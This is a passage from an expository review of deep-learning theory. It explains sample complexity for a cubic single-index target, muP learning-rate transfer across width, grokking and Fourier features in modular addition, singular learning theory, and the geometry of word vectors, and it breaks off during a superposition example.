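The benefit of learning features is easiest to measure on a task with a single feature to find. Suppose each input x has d = 100 independent, normally distributed coordinates, but the label depends only on one weighted combination of them, z = θ·x, through the cubic Hermite polynomial

y = z³ − 3z.

The vector θ has length 1, and the learner has to find its direction. The polynomial makes this hard because it is uncorrelated with z, since the average of z × (z³ − 3z) is 3 − 3 = 0. It is also uncorrelated with every quadratic function of the inputs.

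A kernel that treats all directions alike can't take advantage of the fact that only one matters. *Linearized two-layers neural networks in high dimension* (2019) proves that with between d^ℓ and d^(ℓ+1) samples, such a kernel can fit at most a polynomial of degree ℓ. So it needs on the order of d³ samples to fit a cubic, or a million here. This makes sense because a general cubic in 100 variables has 171,700 third-degree coefficients, far more than the 100 numbers in θ. With far fewer samples, the kernel can fit at most a quadratic, and the best quadratic approximation to this target is zero everywhere.

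Ben Arous, Gheissari and Jagannath (2020), in *Online stochastic gradient descent on non-convex losses from high-dimensional inference*, calculated how many samples gradient descent needs if it uses each one only once. They assume a single unit that already applies the right polynomial, with a weight vector w of length 1. Let m be the overlap w·θ, which is 1 when w points in the direction θ. At a random start, the size of m is about 1/√d, or 0.1, and they assume m is positive.

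The expected loss depends on the overlap through −m³, so its slope is proportional to m², which is tiny at first. With step size δ, each sample raises m by about (δ/d)m² on average. Reaching a sizeable overlap from 1/√d then takes about d^1.5/δ samples. Each sample also adds noise, which after T samples has accumulated to about δ√T/d. To keep this below the starting overlap, δ can be at most √(d/T). Putting that into T = d^1.5/δ gives T = d√T, and so

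T = d².

That is 10,000 samples for d = 100. Ben Arous and colleagues prove that the exponent is right, up to logarithmic factors. Small changes to the task can greatly change the number of samples needed. If y = z³ instead, the label is correlated with z, and slightly more than order d samples are enough.

Training uses nearly all the data to search for the direction. In simulations with 3,000 dimensions, the researchers gave randomly started runs 90 million samples, most of which were needed to reach a noticeable overlap with the direction. Runs that started with an overlap of 0.5 converged within 1.5 million samples. The feature seems to appear suddenly, although the overlap had been growing slowly. Runs from random starts also took different paths through the search phase, so the theory predicts the scale of the search time better than its exact length.

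Later work reduced the requirement further:

| Method | Order of samples | For d = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed kernel | d³ | 1,000,000 |
| Gradient descent, each sample used once | d² | 10,000 |
| The same, with a smoothed loss | d^1.5 | 1,000 |
| Gradient descent that reuses samples | d | 100 |

These numbers leave out constants and logarithmic factors, so they show how the methods compare as d grows, not how many samples an experiment would take. The third row comes from *Smoothing the Landscape Boosts the Signal for SGD* (2023), whose method averages the loss over nearby parameter settings to strengthen the signal relative to the noise.

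Lee, Oko and colleagues (2024), in *Neural network learns low-dimensional polynomials with SGD near the information-theoretic limit*, showed that gradient descent can get below d^1.5 by using the same batch twice. Theorists had proved a matching lower bound, but it applies only to methods that learn solely from correlations with the label. After the first step, the weights contain a trace of each example's label. In the second step, that trace passes through the unit's nonlinearity and multiplies the label again, so the update contains powers of y. Although y is uncorrelated with z, y³ is correlated with it, because the average of z × (z³ − 3z)³ is 324. The cubed labels therefore point towards θ from the start.

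The proof uses a special schedule that trains one layer at a time, and units with specially chosen activation functions. Lee and colleagues also trained an ordinary ReLU network with 1,024 units on the cubic target. When training reused the data, the network reached a low error with a number of samples roughly proportional to d. When training used each sample only once, the network had not found the direction even after on the order of d² samples. Large language models see most of their text about once, so it is unclear which row of the table is the best guide to them. Text is also nothing like independent normal numbers.

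### Predicting which units will carry the feature

Exact theories of the rich regime often end in equations that only a computer can solve. Rubin, Davidovich and Ringel (2025), in *Mitigating the Curse of Detail*, look for a method simple enough to use by hand. They study *Bayesian* networks, a common model of networks after long, noisy training. This model starts with all random networks and gives more weight to those that fit the data. The less likely a random network is to resemble the target by chance, the more data it takes for networks that do resemble it to have most of the weight. The number of samples needed is roughly proportional to minus the logarithm of the probability of a chance resemblance.

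Since nobody can usually calculate the probability exactly, they compare the costs of a few patterns of feature learning known from earlier work. Take a network with two hidden layers and the cubic target from above. If both layers stay lazy, the cost is d³. Suppose instead that M of the N units in the second hidden layer *specialise*, meaning that each comes to track z. The cost is then about

M × d + N/M.

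Specialising a unit is improbable, so each specialised unit adds d, the number of inputs, to the total penalty. But the more units carry the feature, the more easily the output layer can use it. In a network of N units, the penalty is smallest when M = √(N/d) units specialise. With 100 inputs and 10,000 units, ten units specialise, and the penalty is about 2,000 instead of a million. If the width grows in proportion to d, so does the number of samples needed.

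In experiments, networks of different sizes began to learn at about the same ratio of samples to d, as predicted. Widening the first hidden layer moved the specialised units from the first layer to the second, which the calculation had also predicted. Predicting how many units will hold a feature, and in which layer, is closer to what control would require than predicting a sample count. But Rubin and colleagues put the candidate feature into the calculation by hand, since they had built the target from it. Their method does not yet handle several interacting features, and it describes networks at the end of training, not the order in which features emerge. Its steps are also heuristic, so the experiments are the main reason to trust them.

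### Carrying a learning rate from a small model to a large one

The main practical use of the analysis of width has been in choosing hyperparameters. Training a very large model many times to find a good learning rate takes too much compute. Engineers can tune a small model instead, but with the usual settings the best learning rate changes with width.

Greg Yang, Edward Hu and others explain why in *Tensor Programs V* (2022), using a linear network with one input, n hidden units and one output. The network computes f(x) = (V·U)x, where U holds the weights into the hidden units and V holds the weights out of them. Under the usual initialization rule, each entry of U starts with variance 1 and each entry of V with variance 1/n. One gradient step with learning rate 1 changes V to V + cU and U to U + cV, where c is a number of moderate size that depends on the example. The new output contains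 the term c(U·U)x, and U·U is about n. Widening the network from 128 hidden units to 8,192 therefore makes this term about 64 times larger, and training may diverge.

Dividing the learning rate by n brings that term down to cx, but it also shrinks the contribution from the change in U to (c/n)(V·V)x, or about cx/n. In a wide network the input layer then barely learns, which pushes the network into the lazy regime.

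The *maximal update parameterization*, or μP, gives V a learning rate of 1/n and U a learning rate of n, and starts the entries of V with variance 1/n². After one step, the change in V contributes (c/n)(U·U)x to the output and the change in U contributes cn(V·V)x. Both are about cx, whatever the width. The parameterization is called maximal because each layer changes as much as it can without making the output grow without limit as the width increases.

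Suppose an engineer has tuned a network with two hidden layers of 128 units, using plain gradient descent, and found that a learning rate of 0.1 works best. The new network has hidden layers of 8,192 units, 64 times as wide. Under μP, the learning rate becomes

- 0.1 × 64 = 6.4 for the input weights and the constants in the hidden units,
- 0.1 for the weights between the hidden layers,
- 0.1 / 64 ≈ 0.0016 for the output weights.

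The starting variance of the output weights also has to be 64 times smaller than the usual rule would make it at the new width. The learning rates change differently with Adam, a common optimiser for language models. The rate for the input weights stays the same, while the rates for the hidden and output weights fall by a factor of 64.

The researchers tested this kind of network on CIFAR-10. Under the usual rule, the best learning rate shifted by about a factor of ten between widths 256 and 8,192, and the smallest network's best rate gave very poor results in the largest. Under μP, the best rate at width 128 was still the best at 8,192.

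### How well the transfer works

The tests in *Tensor Programs V* on language models and translation used the same method. The team tried many random combinations of settings on a small "proxy" model, then copied the best one to the large model without tuning the large model itself.

The cleanest comparison is on German-to-English translation, with a target model of 40 million parameters and a proxy of 4 million. The same computing budget covered 64 combinations of settings on the proxy but only five on the target. Over 25 repetitions of the search, the median translation score was 35.33 when settings were tuned on the proxy and transferred with μP, and 35.00 when they were tuned directly on the target. Copying settings without μP made training diverge.

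For BERT, an early language model, researchers tried 256 combinations of settings on a proxy model with 13 million parameters. The search used about as much compute as training the 350-million-parameter version once. With the best settings from the search, that larger version reached a test loss of 1.683, compared with 1.731 using settings other engineers had published.

The largest test used a version of GPT-3 with 6.7 billion parameters. Reducing its width from 4,096 to 256 gave a proxy of about 40 million parameters, and tuning the proxy took 7 percent as much compute as training the full model. With the settings found this way, the full μP model had a validation loss of 1.98, against 2.03 for a rerun with the original settings, and performed about as well overall as a published model twice its size. Some of the gain may come from other differences, because the rerun mistakenly used a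 different form of attention and the team trained the μP model at higher numerical precision after it kept diverging. The μP model also did worse than the rerun on one language test with several worked examples in the prompt. The saving in compute is therefore better established than the gain in quality.

Some settings do not transfer. The best values for dropout and weight decay, which limit overfitting, depend on the amount of data as well as the size of the model. The best size for the starting weights transferred across widths but not across depths. Transfer across depth also has weaker theoretical support, because a network can become infinitely deep in more than one way. Simon and colleagues describe two rules, one that multiplies each layer's contribution by 1/depth and one that multiplies it by 1/√depth. They cite a 2025 study by Dey and colleagues in which the two rules lead to qualitatively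 different solutions in transformers, the architecture of most language models, and say it is not yet clear which rule matters more.

The explanation of why transfer across width is useful also has a gap. If the proxy were wide enough to behave just like the large model, nobody would need the large one. Transfer saves money only if the best settings stop changing at a modest width while the network keeps improving, and *Tensor Programs V* leaves this unexplained. According to Simon and colleagues, work by Noci and colleagues in 2024, and by Ghosh and colleagues and Hayou in 2025, has begun to explain it. A few spectral statistics, which are quantities computed from the eigenvalues of matrices, seem to settle quickly as width grows, and they approximately determine the best settings. Simon and colleagues still consider the theory incomplete because it describes infinite width and does not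 fully account for how well transfer works in practice.

### How much credit theory deserves

*Tensor Programs V* presents μP as the first major practical result of the theory behind it, and Simon and colleagues describe this line of work as highly successful. In his interview with Imbue, Simon compared the approach to building a scale model of a bridge. The scale model is informative only if the engineer knows how stress and strain change with size, and μP provides the equivalent knowledge for a network's width. Simon also said that μP was used a lot around the time of GPT-4 and GPT-5, but gave no source.

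Critics reply that engineers could have found the same rules by experiment or derived them from a toy model, and some doubt that the theory has helped much with real language models. They are largely right about toy models, since the linear network above is enough to suggest how the input and output layers should scale, without the heavy mathematics of the earlier papers. But a toy model that yields a correct and unexpected rule is still theory, and it takes little work to analyze.

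To find the μP rules by experiment, someone would have to vary the learning rates and starting sizes of different layers separately. Plotting the best overall learning rate against width would not reveal the rules, because wide networks under the usual rule do worse even at their best learning rate. A large company could run the necessary experiments. Simon described teams in the big laboratories that measure how each setting scales with the others and only then ask a theorist why. So theory may not have been the only way to find μP, but it may have explained the result and saved effort, especially for whoever trains the largest models.

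μP gives control over the cost and stability of training. It ensures that a wide network's hidden activations change by a useful amount, but it doesn't determine what they represent.

We also can't assume that safety test results carry over from small models to large ones as the best settings do. Small and large models behave differently even when the same settings are best for both, so the absence of a dangerous capability in a small model is weak evidence that a larger one trained with those settings will lack it too.

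## Modular addition: how a network comes to use an algorithm

Researchers have worked out almost exactly what a trained network computes for one small arithmetic task, modular addition, and have tried to derive that computation from the training set-up using several theories.

The task is addition modulo p, which works like adding hours on a clock with p hours, numbered from 0 to p − 1. When a sum reaches p or more, we subtract p. On a five-hour clock, 3 + 4 gives 7 − 5 = 2. There are only p² possible questions, so a researcher can train a network on some of them and test it on all the rest.

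Power and colleagues reported in 2022 that a network can answer all its training questions correctly but keep failing on new ones for a long time, then abruptly start getting those right too. Researchers call this delayed jump *grokking*.

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, studied how such a network computes its answers. Their network was a one-layer transformer with four attention heads and 512 hidden units, and they set p = 113. It reads two numbers and gives every possible answer a score. They trained it on 30 percent of the 12,769 pairs, with *weight decay*, which shrinks every parameter slightly at each step, so a weight stays large only if gradient updates keep offsetting the shrinkage. Training accuracy soon reached 100 percent. Accuracy on the other pairs stayed low until around the 10,000th pass through the training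 data, or *epoch*, and then rose to nearly 100 percent.

### Addition as rotation

The network adds by placing numbers on a circle and rotating them. For a chosen frequency k, the number a sits at the angle A = 2πka/p, and b sits at the angle B in the same way. The input layer supplies the sine and cosine of both angles. The middle of the network combines them using two identities from school trigonometry:

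cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B

sin(A + B) = sin A cos B + cos A sin B

The output layer then gives each candidate answer c, whose angle is C, the score cos(A + B − C). The score is largest when A + B − C is zero or a whole number of turns, which happens when c is the correct sum modulo p.

Take p = 5, k = 1 and the question 3 + 4. Each number is 72 degrees further round than the last, so 3 sits at 216 degrees and 4 at 288. The identities give

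cos(A + B) = (−0.809)(0.309) − (−0.588)(−0.951) = −0.809

sin(A + B) = (−0.588)(0.309) + (−0.809)(−0.951) = 0.588

and these are the coordinates of 144 degrees, where 2 sits. The two angles add up to 504 degrees, a full turn plus 144, so the circle takes care of subtracting 5. The first row of the table shows the resulting scores.

| Candidate answer | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
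| Score with k = 1 | −0.81 | 0.31 | 1 | 0.31 | −0.81 |
| Score with k = 2 | 0.31 | −0.81 | 1 | −0.81 | 0.31 |
| Sum | −0.5 | −0.5 | 2 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

One frequency is enough to pick out the right answer, but on a larger clock the margin is tiny. With p = 113, the right answer would score 1 and the closest wrong answers 0.998. A second frequency puts the numbers round the circle in a different order, so different wrong answers come close. When the waves are added together, they largely cancel everywhere except at the correct sum. The network that Nanda and colleagues studied used five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five counted equally, the right answer would score 5 and the closest wrong answer about 2.6.

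### Checking the algorithm by intervention

The researchers first noticed that the weights that read in the numbers consisted almost entirely of a few waves, called *Fourier features* because Fourier analysis splits any pattern into waves. These features could have been a convenient description that had little to do with how the network got its answers, so the researchers changed parts of the network and measured the effect.

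Replacing the real activations of 433 of the 512 hidden units with a simple formula in the sines and cosines of one frequency raised the test loss by only 3 percent and did not change accuracy. Deleting any one of the five key frequencies from the output scores made the loss much worse. Deleting everything except the key frequencies lowered the loss by 70 percent, so the deleted part had been noise.

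Four more runs from different random starts produced the same algorithm, but each used three or four frequencies, mostly different from those of the first run. A good derivation should therefore explain why the algorithm is more predictable than the particular frequencies.

### Three phases behind one jump

A *progress measure* is a number computed from a network's internals that changes smoothly as a mechanism forms, so it can reveal the mechanism before behaviour changes. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of mechanistic interpretability, researchers usually derive the measure from the finished network and apply it to copies saved earlier in training. Nanda and colleagues did this with two measures. *Restricted loss* is the error when the output keeps only the key frequencies, so it is low when rotation alone can produce the answers. *Excluded loss* is the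 error on the training questions when the key frequencies are removed, so it is low when the network can answer from memory.

In the first 1,400 epochs, the network memorised the training examples. Excluded loss fell along with the training loss, and restricted loss stayed high. Between epochs 1,400 and 9,400, the ordinary training and test losses hardly moved, but excluded loss rose and restricted loss began to fall, because the network gradually came to rely on rotation even for questions it had memorised. From epoch 9,400 to about 14,000, weight decay removed what was left of the memorised solution and the test loss suddenly dropped, so the jump in accuracy came after the algorithm had formed.

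Nanda and colleagues conclude that grokking is gradual rather than sudden. *Grokking as a Falsifiable Finite-Size Transition* (2026) compares systems of different sizes, as physicists do to distinguish true phase transitions from smooth changes, and finds strong evidence against a smooth change. The two findings are compatible if a mechanism can develop steadily within one run while the switch between memorising and generalising becomes a true phase transition as system size increases.

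The delay before generalisation depends on the training set-up. Without weight decay or some other form of regularisation, the network never generalised. With at least 60 percent of the pairs to train on, it generalised immediately, and with 20 percent or less it still had not generalised after 40,000 epochs. *Grokking vs. Learning* (2025) moves smoothly between grokking and ordinary learning by multiplying the starting weights by a constant, while keeping the data, architecture and regularisation the same. Larger starting weights favour memorisation, which is consistent with the view that grokking is a late escape from the lazy regime.

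In the explanation by Varma and colleagues (2023), weight decay eventually favours the generalising solution because it needs smaller weights than memorising does to produce equally confident answers. They used this account to make new predictions, including "ungrokking", in which a network that has already generalised goes back to memorising when training continues on too little data. *Understanding AI from the Inside* reports that experiments confirmed ungrokking.

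### Why waves give the largest margin

A network can get every answer right without its weights forming waves. *Feature emergence via margin maximization* (Morwani, Edelman and colleagues, 2023) constructs one whose weights are spread over many frequencies, and uses the *margin* to explain why training does not produce such networks. The margin is the gap between the scores of the right answer and the highest-scoring wrong one, on the question where that gap is smallest. Doubling all the weights would enlarge every gap, so margins are only comparable between networks whose weights have the same total size. An earlier theorem shows that as the penalty on large weights shrinks towards zero, the network with the lowest penalised loss approaches the largest possible margin.

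They study a network with one hidden layer, in which each unit adds

(u_a + v_b)² × w_c

to the score of answer c, where u, v and w are the unit's weights for the two inputs and the output. When they average the gap between right and wrong answers over all questions, each frequency contributes a product of three strengths, one each from u, v and w. Suppose a unit has a fixed budget for the sum of its squared strengths. If it divides the budget equally between two frequencies, each strength falls by a factor of √2 and each product by a factor of about 2.83. The two products together then come to only 71 percent of what one frequency would have given. The best unit therefore puts everything into a single wave.

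The network as a whole separates the right answer from the wrong ones by a larger gap when it uses several frequencies. On the five-hour clock, putting the whole output on k = 1 gives a gap of 1 − 0.31 = 0.69. Splitting it equally between k = 1 and k = 2 keeps the right answer at 1 and puts every wrong answer at −0.25, a gap of 1.25. Morwani and colleagues prove that with at least 4(p − 1) units, every network with the largest margin has one frequency per unit and uses every available frequency in at least one unit.

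In trained networks of this kind, the margin approached the predicted maximum, and each unit settled on almost exactly one frequency. With ReLU units and the usual penalty on squared weights, the strongest frequency typically held about 90 percent of a unit's power. But the theorem assumes squared units, a special way of measuring weight size, and training on all pairs. It also predicts that a network for p = 113 will use all 56 frequencies, whereas the transformer used five. The margin argument is therefore better at explaining why each unit carries one wave than how many waves the network uses. It also doesn't show that gradient descent reaches the solution with the largest margin.

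### Picking up one wave at a time

Kunin, Marchetti and colleagues (2025), in *Alternating Gradient Flows*, turn the saddle-to-saddle picture into an explicit step-by-step description of how two-layer networks train from tiny starting weights. At first every unit is dormant, too small to affect the output. Each dormant unit grows slowly while turning towards the pattern that best matches the remaining error. The first to reach a set size becomes active. All the active units then adjust together until the loss stops falling, which leaves a new remaining error for the dormant units to match.

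In this version of modular addition, the input for the number a is a fixed pattern of p values, shifted round by a places. Like any pattern, it is a sum of waves. Each wave pulls on a dormant unit in proportion to the cube of the wave's strength, so a wave half as strong pulls an eighth as hard. In one experiment, p was 20 and the pattern contained three waves of strength 10, 5 and 2.5. The theory predicts that the loss starts at 6.56 and falls in steps to 1.56, 0.31 and zero as the network learns the waves from strongest to weakest. Training followed this sequence closely. Singular values set the order of learning in a deep linear network in a similar way, but this network is nonlinear.

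The usual encoding, in which each number has its own input, makes all the waves equally strong, so the rule gives no order. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows that the random starting weights then determine which frequency comes to dominate each unit. It is one that starts relatively strong and whose input and output waves are already nearly in step. This explains why runs from different random starts can end with different frequencies, and it limits what anyone could forecast from the data alone. When He and colleagues trained 512 units with p = 23, the units together covered all 11 possible frequencies.

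Nobody has proved in general that alternating gradient flows match real training, even for two-layer networks, and Kunin and colleagues note that loss curves in practice do not always show steps. They also trained on every pair of numbers, which left no unseen pairs to test, so their account does not cover grokking. Work by He and colleagues does cover it. They describe grokking as memorisation followed by two stages, in which weight decay first prunes noise and then refines the waves.

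### Deriving the waves from the data

In *Probability-Signature Dynamics*, Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026) object that He and colleagues assume waves are relevant by writing the weights as waves from the start. They instead start from the training data, tabulating for each first number x how often each second number y occurs with each answer z. Under modular addition, z is always y moved x places round the clock, so every table describes a shift. Waves are the patterns that keep a single frequency under every shift, with only their position changing. While the weights are small, these tables control the main part of the gradient, so training acts on each frequency separately.

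For one frequency in one unit, suppose the three wave strengths are equal and the waves are in step. The equations then reduce to

da/dt = a(Ca − D),

where a is the strength, C a constant set by the task and network, and D the amount of weight decay. A wave that starts below D/C dies out. One that starts above it grows, and the stronger it gets the faster it grows, so the leading frequency soon leaves the others behind. Weight decay acts as a threshold for survival.

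To test the role of weight decay, Wang and colleagues trained a two-layer network on 80 percent of the pairs, with random answers for a tenth of them:

| Weight decay | Correct training answers | Random training answers | Unseen questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | learned | learned | all wrong |
| 0.0001 | almost all learned | almost all learned | almost all right |
| 0.0005 | learned | ignored | right |
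| 0.001 | training failed | training failed | training failed |

One setting determined whether the network only memorised, learned the rule along with the exceptions, or learned the rule and ignored the errors. This control is useful, but only a narrow range of values works. Wang and colleagues also applied the method to another operation, XOR, and found the frequency they had predicted. Their derivation comes closest to predicting a feature's form before training, but it covers only two-layer networks with small weights.

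### The geometry of the loss

*Singular learning theory*, which goes back to the mathematician Sumio Watanabe, gives a rival account that requires no knowledge of waves. Many parameter settings can produce the same behaviour, so good solutions form regions, some much larger than others. The theory measures this with the *local learning coefficient* λ. Near a solution, the volume of settings whose loss lies within ε of the minimum shrinks roughly as ε^λ as ε gets smaller, so a low λ means a large region. If the loss is w² for a single parameter w, λ is 1/2 and the loss stays below 0.0001 for w between −0.01 and 0.01. If the loss is w⁴, λ is 1/4 and that range is ten times as wide.

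With n training examples, the theory ranks regions by their *free energy*, approximately

F = nL + λ log n,

where L is the lowest training loss in the region. A region with lower free energy is more probable under Bayesian learning. Suppose a simple solution has L = 0.1 and λ = 5, and a complicated one has L = 0 and λ = 20. With 100 examples, their free energies are about 33 and 92, so the simple solution wins. With 10,000 they are about 1,046 and 184, and the complicated one wins. The switch, near 1,040 examples, is a phase transition. When two solutions fit the training data equally well, as memorising and rotating do, the one with lower λ wins. *Grokking From Abstraction to Intelligence* (2026) describes this as a formal version of Occam's razor, and *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) treats grokking as the selection of one such region over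 another.

*Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions* (2025) tests whether free energy can be used to predict when a model will grok. It uses small models known to grok, because researchers can train them many times and collect good statistics. Measuring λ is the hard part. The standard method takes a random walk from the trained parameters to estimate how much of the nearby parameter space has similarly low loss, and its settings need careful tuning to keep the walk stable.

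A drop in λ, even at exactly the right moment, would show that the solution had become simpler but would not identify the new solution. The original transformer also fits the theory poorly. Each training step used the whole training set, so no random sampling pushed the network towards roomier regions, and without regularisation it did not grok. A Bayesian can count weight decay as part of the prior, but then the geometry of the loss only partly explains grokking. λ is attractive for control because, in principle, someone could measure it without first reverse-engineering the network.

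### From arithmetic to language models

At epoch 9,000, the transformer could not add numbers it had not seen, although the algorithm for doing so had largely formed. Park and colleagues' image generators showed a similar gap between ability and behaviour. Here, though, the internal measure depended on a lot of prior knowledge. Nanda and colleagues took the key frequencies from the finished network. They also tried computing excluded loss for all 56 frequencies and taking the largest value, which does not require the finished network but still requires knowing to look for waves. Neither measure predicted when the jump would come, and the researchers say they lack a general notion of a critical point that would make such a prediction possible.

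It was easy to check that the network works because anyone can compare its answers to all 12,769 questions with the correct ones. That method does not carry over to language models either, because there is no complete list of questions and answers to check them against, and for many of the behaviours that matter there is no agreed right answer.

Some of the findings also apply to language models. Kunin and colleagues cite Zhou and colleagues (2024) and Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), who found Fourier features in large pretrained models doing arithmetic. *Understanding AI from the Inside* says, however, that grokking appears almost exclusively in closed domains, although general-purpose language models have shown something conceptually similar.

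*Grokking in LLM Pretraining?* (2025) looks for grokking in OLMoE, a language model with public training checkpoints. The study takes ten evenly spaced checkpoints and counts a piece of training text as memorised once the model's loss on it becomes and stays low. It measures generalisation on benchmarks in mathematics, code, common-sense questions and specialist questions, after extra training to follow instructions. It counts as grokking any case where benchmark answers become reliably correct only after the model has memorised related text. This is a reasonable adaptation, but ten checkpoints cannot show whether a change was sudden, and the extra training may itself affect the result. More importantly, nobody has worked out the algorithms a language model uses for most of these tasks, so researchers have no equivalent of modular addition's key frequencies to keep or remove.

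## Word vectors and language models: concepts as directions

Researchers could recognise the circles in modular addition because they knew what the network had to compute. They rarely know this for language models, so they usually start by assuming that concepts take a particular form. A layer with 1,000 units produces 1,000 activations for each token, which we can treat as the coordinates of a point in a 1,000-dimensional space. According to the *linear representation hypothesis*, a concept corresponds to a direction in that space.

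The hypothesis includes three claims: that the concept has a direction, that we can read the concept by measuring how far the activations extend along that direction, and that adding the direction to the activations changes the model's behaviour accordingly. Suppose a layer has three units and the direction for "French" is (0.6, 0, 0.8). If the activations are (2, 0, 1), multiplying matching numbers and adding the results gives a reading of 2. Adding the direction raises the reading to 3, and if the third claim holds, the model should become more likely to continue in French. It might not, because later layers may not use a property even if we can read it from the activations.

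Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) point out in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* that the hypothesis has usually included a further claim, that the activations at any moment are a sum of only a few such directions from a large set.

### Analogies from word counts

Theory is strongest for *word vectors*, also called word embeddings, which give each word a fixed list of a few hundred numbers. Word2vec, a method Mikolov and colleagues published in 2013, learns these lists only from which words appear near each other. Its vectors can complete analogies, although it isn't trained to do so. For example, if we take the vector for "king", subtract "man" and add "woman", the nearest word is "queen".

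Levy and Goldberg showed in 2014 that word2vec, given enough dimensions, would make the product of two words' vectors equal to the logarithm of a ratio. The ratio is how often the two words occur together, divided by how often they would do so by chance. The analogy follows if royalty and gender each multiply this ratio by a fixed amount. Here are some invented ratios:

| | near "throne" | near "prince" |
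|---|---|---|
| king | 8 | 32 |
| man | 1 | 4 |
| woman | 1 | 0.5 |
| queen | 8 | 4 |

In base-2 logarithms, "king" is (3, 5), "man" is (0, 2), "woman" is (0, −1) and "queen" is (3, 2). King − man + woman is therefore (3, 2), the same as "queen". If this holds for every neighbouring word, the same sum must hold for the vectors. *Towards Understanding Linear Word Analogies* (2018) gives the conditions for this when vectors reproduce the statistics exactly, and explains why analogies still hold with some noise.

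The logarithm matters because the raw ratios in the second column would give 32 − 4 + 0.5 = 28.5 instead of 4. *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings* (2025) studies vectors built from raw ratios, in a model where each word is a combination of yes-or-no attributes. Nearly perfect analogies then require each attribute to have a weak effect, all the effects to be about equally strong, and the vectors to have at most one more dimension than there are attributes. Weak effects help because multiplying them is almost the same as adding them. For example, 1.1 × 1.1 is 1.21, which is close to 1 + 0.1 + 0.1 = 1.2.

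### Solving the training equations for real text

Real word vectors don't have enough dimensions to match all the logarithms. With 10,000 words and 200 dimensions, the usual least-squares approximation gets only 8.4 percent of a standard set of analogy questions right, whereas word2vec gets 68.0 percent. The approximation does badly because the logarithm approaches minus infinity for pairs of words that almost never appear together, and those pairs mostly determine the fit.

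Karkada, Simon and colleagues (2025), in *Closed-Form Training Dynamics Reveal Learned Features and Linear Structure in Word2Vec-like Models*, found a better target. They replaced word2vec's loss with a polynomial that approximates it while the vectors are small, and they chose convenient weights for the word pairs. Training then amounts to approximating a table with the entries

M = (P_ij − P_i P_j) / ½(P_ij + P_i P_j),

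where P_ij is how often words i and j occur together and P_i P_j is how often they would by chance. The entry is 0 for a pair that meets exactly as often as chance predicts, 1 for a pair that meets three times as often, and −2 for a pair that never meets, so nothing becomes infinite.

Vectors with d dimensions end up containing the d strongest patterns in this table, which are its top d eigenvectors. Each pattern grows along the same S-shaped curve as a mode in a deep linear network, with its eigenvalue in place of the singular value, so the strongest patterns again come first. Unlike the earlier solution, this one doesn't require whitened inputs or aligned starting weights, although the argument for random starting weights is not yet a full proof.

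The researchers trained these simplified models on 2 billion tokens of Wikipedia, and the models answered 65.1 percent of the analogy questions correctly. The three strongest patterns corresponded to biography, government and geography, and patterns for warfare and Britain came a little later. From about the hundredth on, the patterns had no recognisable meaning. Researchers can also skip training and instead count the words, build the table and extract its patterns. That took about ten minutes on one consumer graphics card and gave vectors that scored 66.3 percent. So for this task, researchers can calculate from the text alone which concepts the vectors will contain and in what order training will add them.

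Gender is a combination of these patterns rather than a single one. Karkada and colleagues examined differences such as man − woman and king − queen, and found that each consists mainly of a few strong patterns plus noise from many weak ones. As training adds patterns, the differences for one concept first become more alike, then the noise makes them less alike. The more alike a concept's differences were at their peak, the better its analogy scores. "The gender direction" is therefore an average over examples, and some concepts have a much clearer average than others.

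### Why the months form a circle

If we plot the word vectors for the twelve months along their two main directions of variation, they lie on a circle in calendar order. Large language models arrange the months in the same way. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) traces the circle to a symmetry in text. How often two months occur together depends mainly on how far apart they are in the calendar, so March and May occur together about as often as August and October.

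A table with this symmetry looks the same if we shift every month by the same amount. As in modular addition, its basic patterns are therefore waves. Let a position in the year run from −1 to 1, and suppose that co-occurrence falls off with the gap between months as e^(−gap/σ). The wave that completes n cycles a year then contributes a variance proportional to

2σ / (1 + π²n²σ²).

With σ = 0.5, which is three months, the annual wave contributes about three times as much as the half-yearly one and almost seven times as much as the four-monthly one. The sine and cosine of the annual wave together trace a circle, and the faster waves add ripples in further dimensions. The same mathematics applies to historical years, but they don't wrap round, so they form an open curve from which a linear readout can estimate the year. In a two-dimensional version, the vectors for American states form a distorted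 map.

When Karkada and colleagues deleted all information about how often months occur with one another, the months' 1,000-dimensional vectors still formed a circle in the correct order. They left out "May" because it has other meanings. The use of words such as "ski", "beach" and "hurricane" also depends on the season, and each month's associations with these words are enough to place it in the year. The circle appeared with only a few strongly seasonal words, but not with a set of number words. The deletion affects only 144 entries in the co-occurrence table, and the seasonal pattern gets stronger as the number of seasonal words grows.

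Someone who filters training data to keep a concept out of a model may achieve little by removing the sentences that state a relationship directly, if many other words carry the same information.

The predicted shapes agree well with measurements in large language models, but the proofs are about word vectors, and a language model's activations also depend on context. When a prompt makes clear that "May" is a month, the circle becomes more regular from layer to layer, and the theory doesn't explain how. Other work is extending the theory. *Geometry of Semantics in Next-Token Prediction* (2025) applies a similar analysis to a simplified model that predicts the next token, and again finds that concepts are the main patterns in the data's statistics. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) analyzes concepts that form a tree, such as kinds of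 animal, using the fact that words co-occur less the further apart they are on the tree.

### Five features in two dimensions

In the theory of word vectors, a model with 200 dimensions keeps 200 patterns and discards the rest. Language models seem to hold far more concepts than they have dimensions. Elhage, Hume and colleagues, most of them at the AI company Anthropic, built a small network to show how this could happen (*Toy Models of Superposition*, 2022).

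The network receives n features, compresses them into a smaller number of activations h, and tries to recover them:

h = Wx

x′ = max(0, Wᵀh + b)

Each column of W is the direction the network gives to one feature, and b contains a constant for each output. The researchers chose how important each feature was to the loss and how often it was absent.

With five features and two dimensions, what the network stored depended on how rare the features were. When all five were always present, it stored the two most important ones in directions at right angles and did not store the others. When each was absent 80 percent of the time, it stored four features as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90 percent, it stored all five, with their directions forming a pentagon. Storing more features than there are dimensions is called *superposition*.

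We can check that a pentagon works. Number the directions 1 to 5 in order round it. Give each a squared length of 1.447 and set every constant to −0.447. If only feature 1 is present, at strength 1, the outputs before the cut at zero are

1, 0, −1.62, −1.62, 0,

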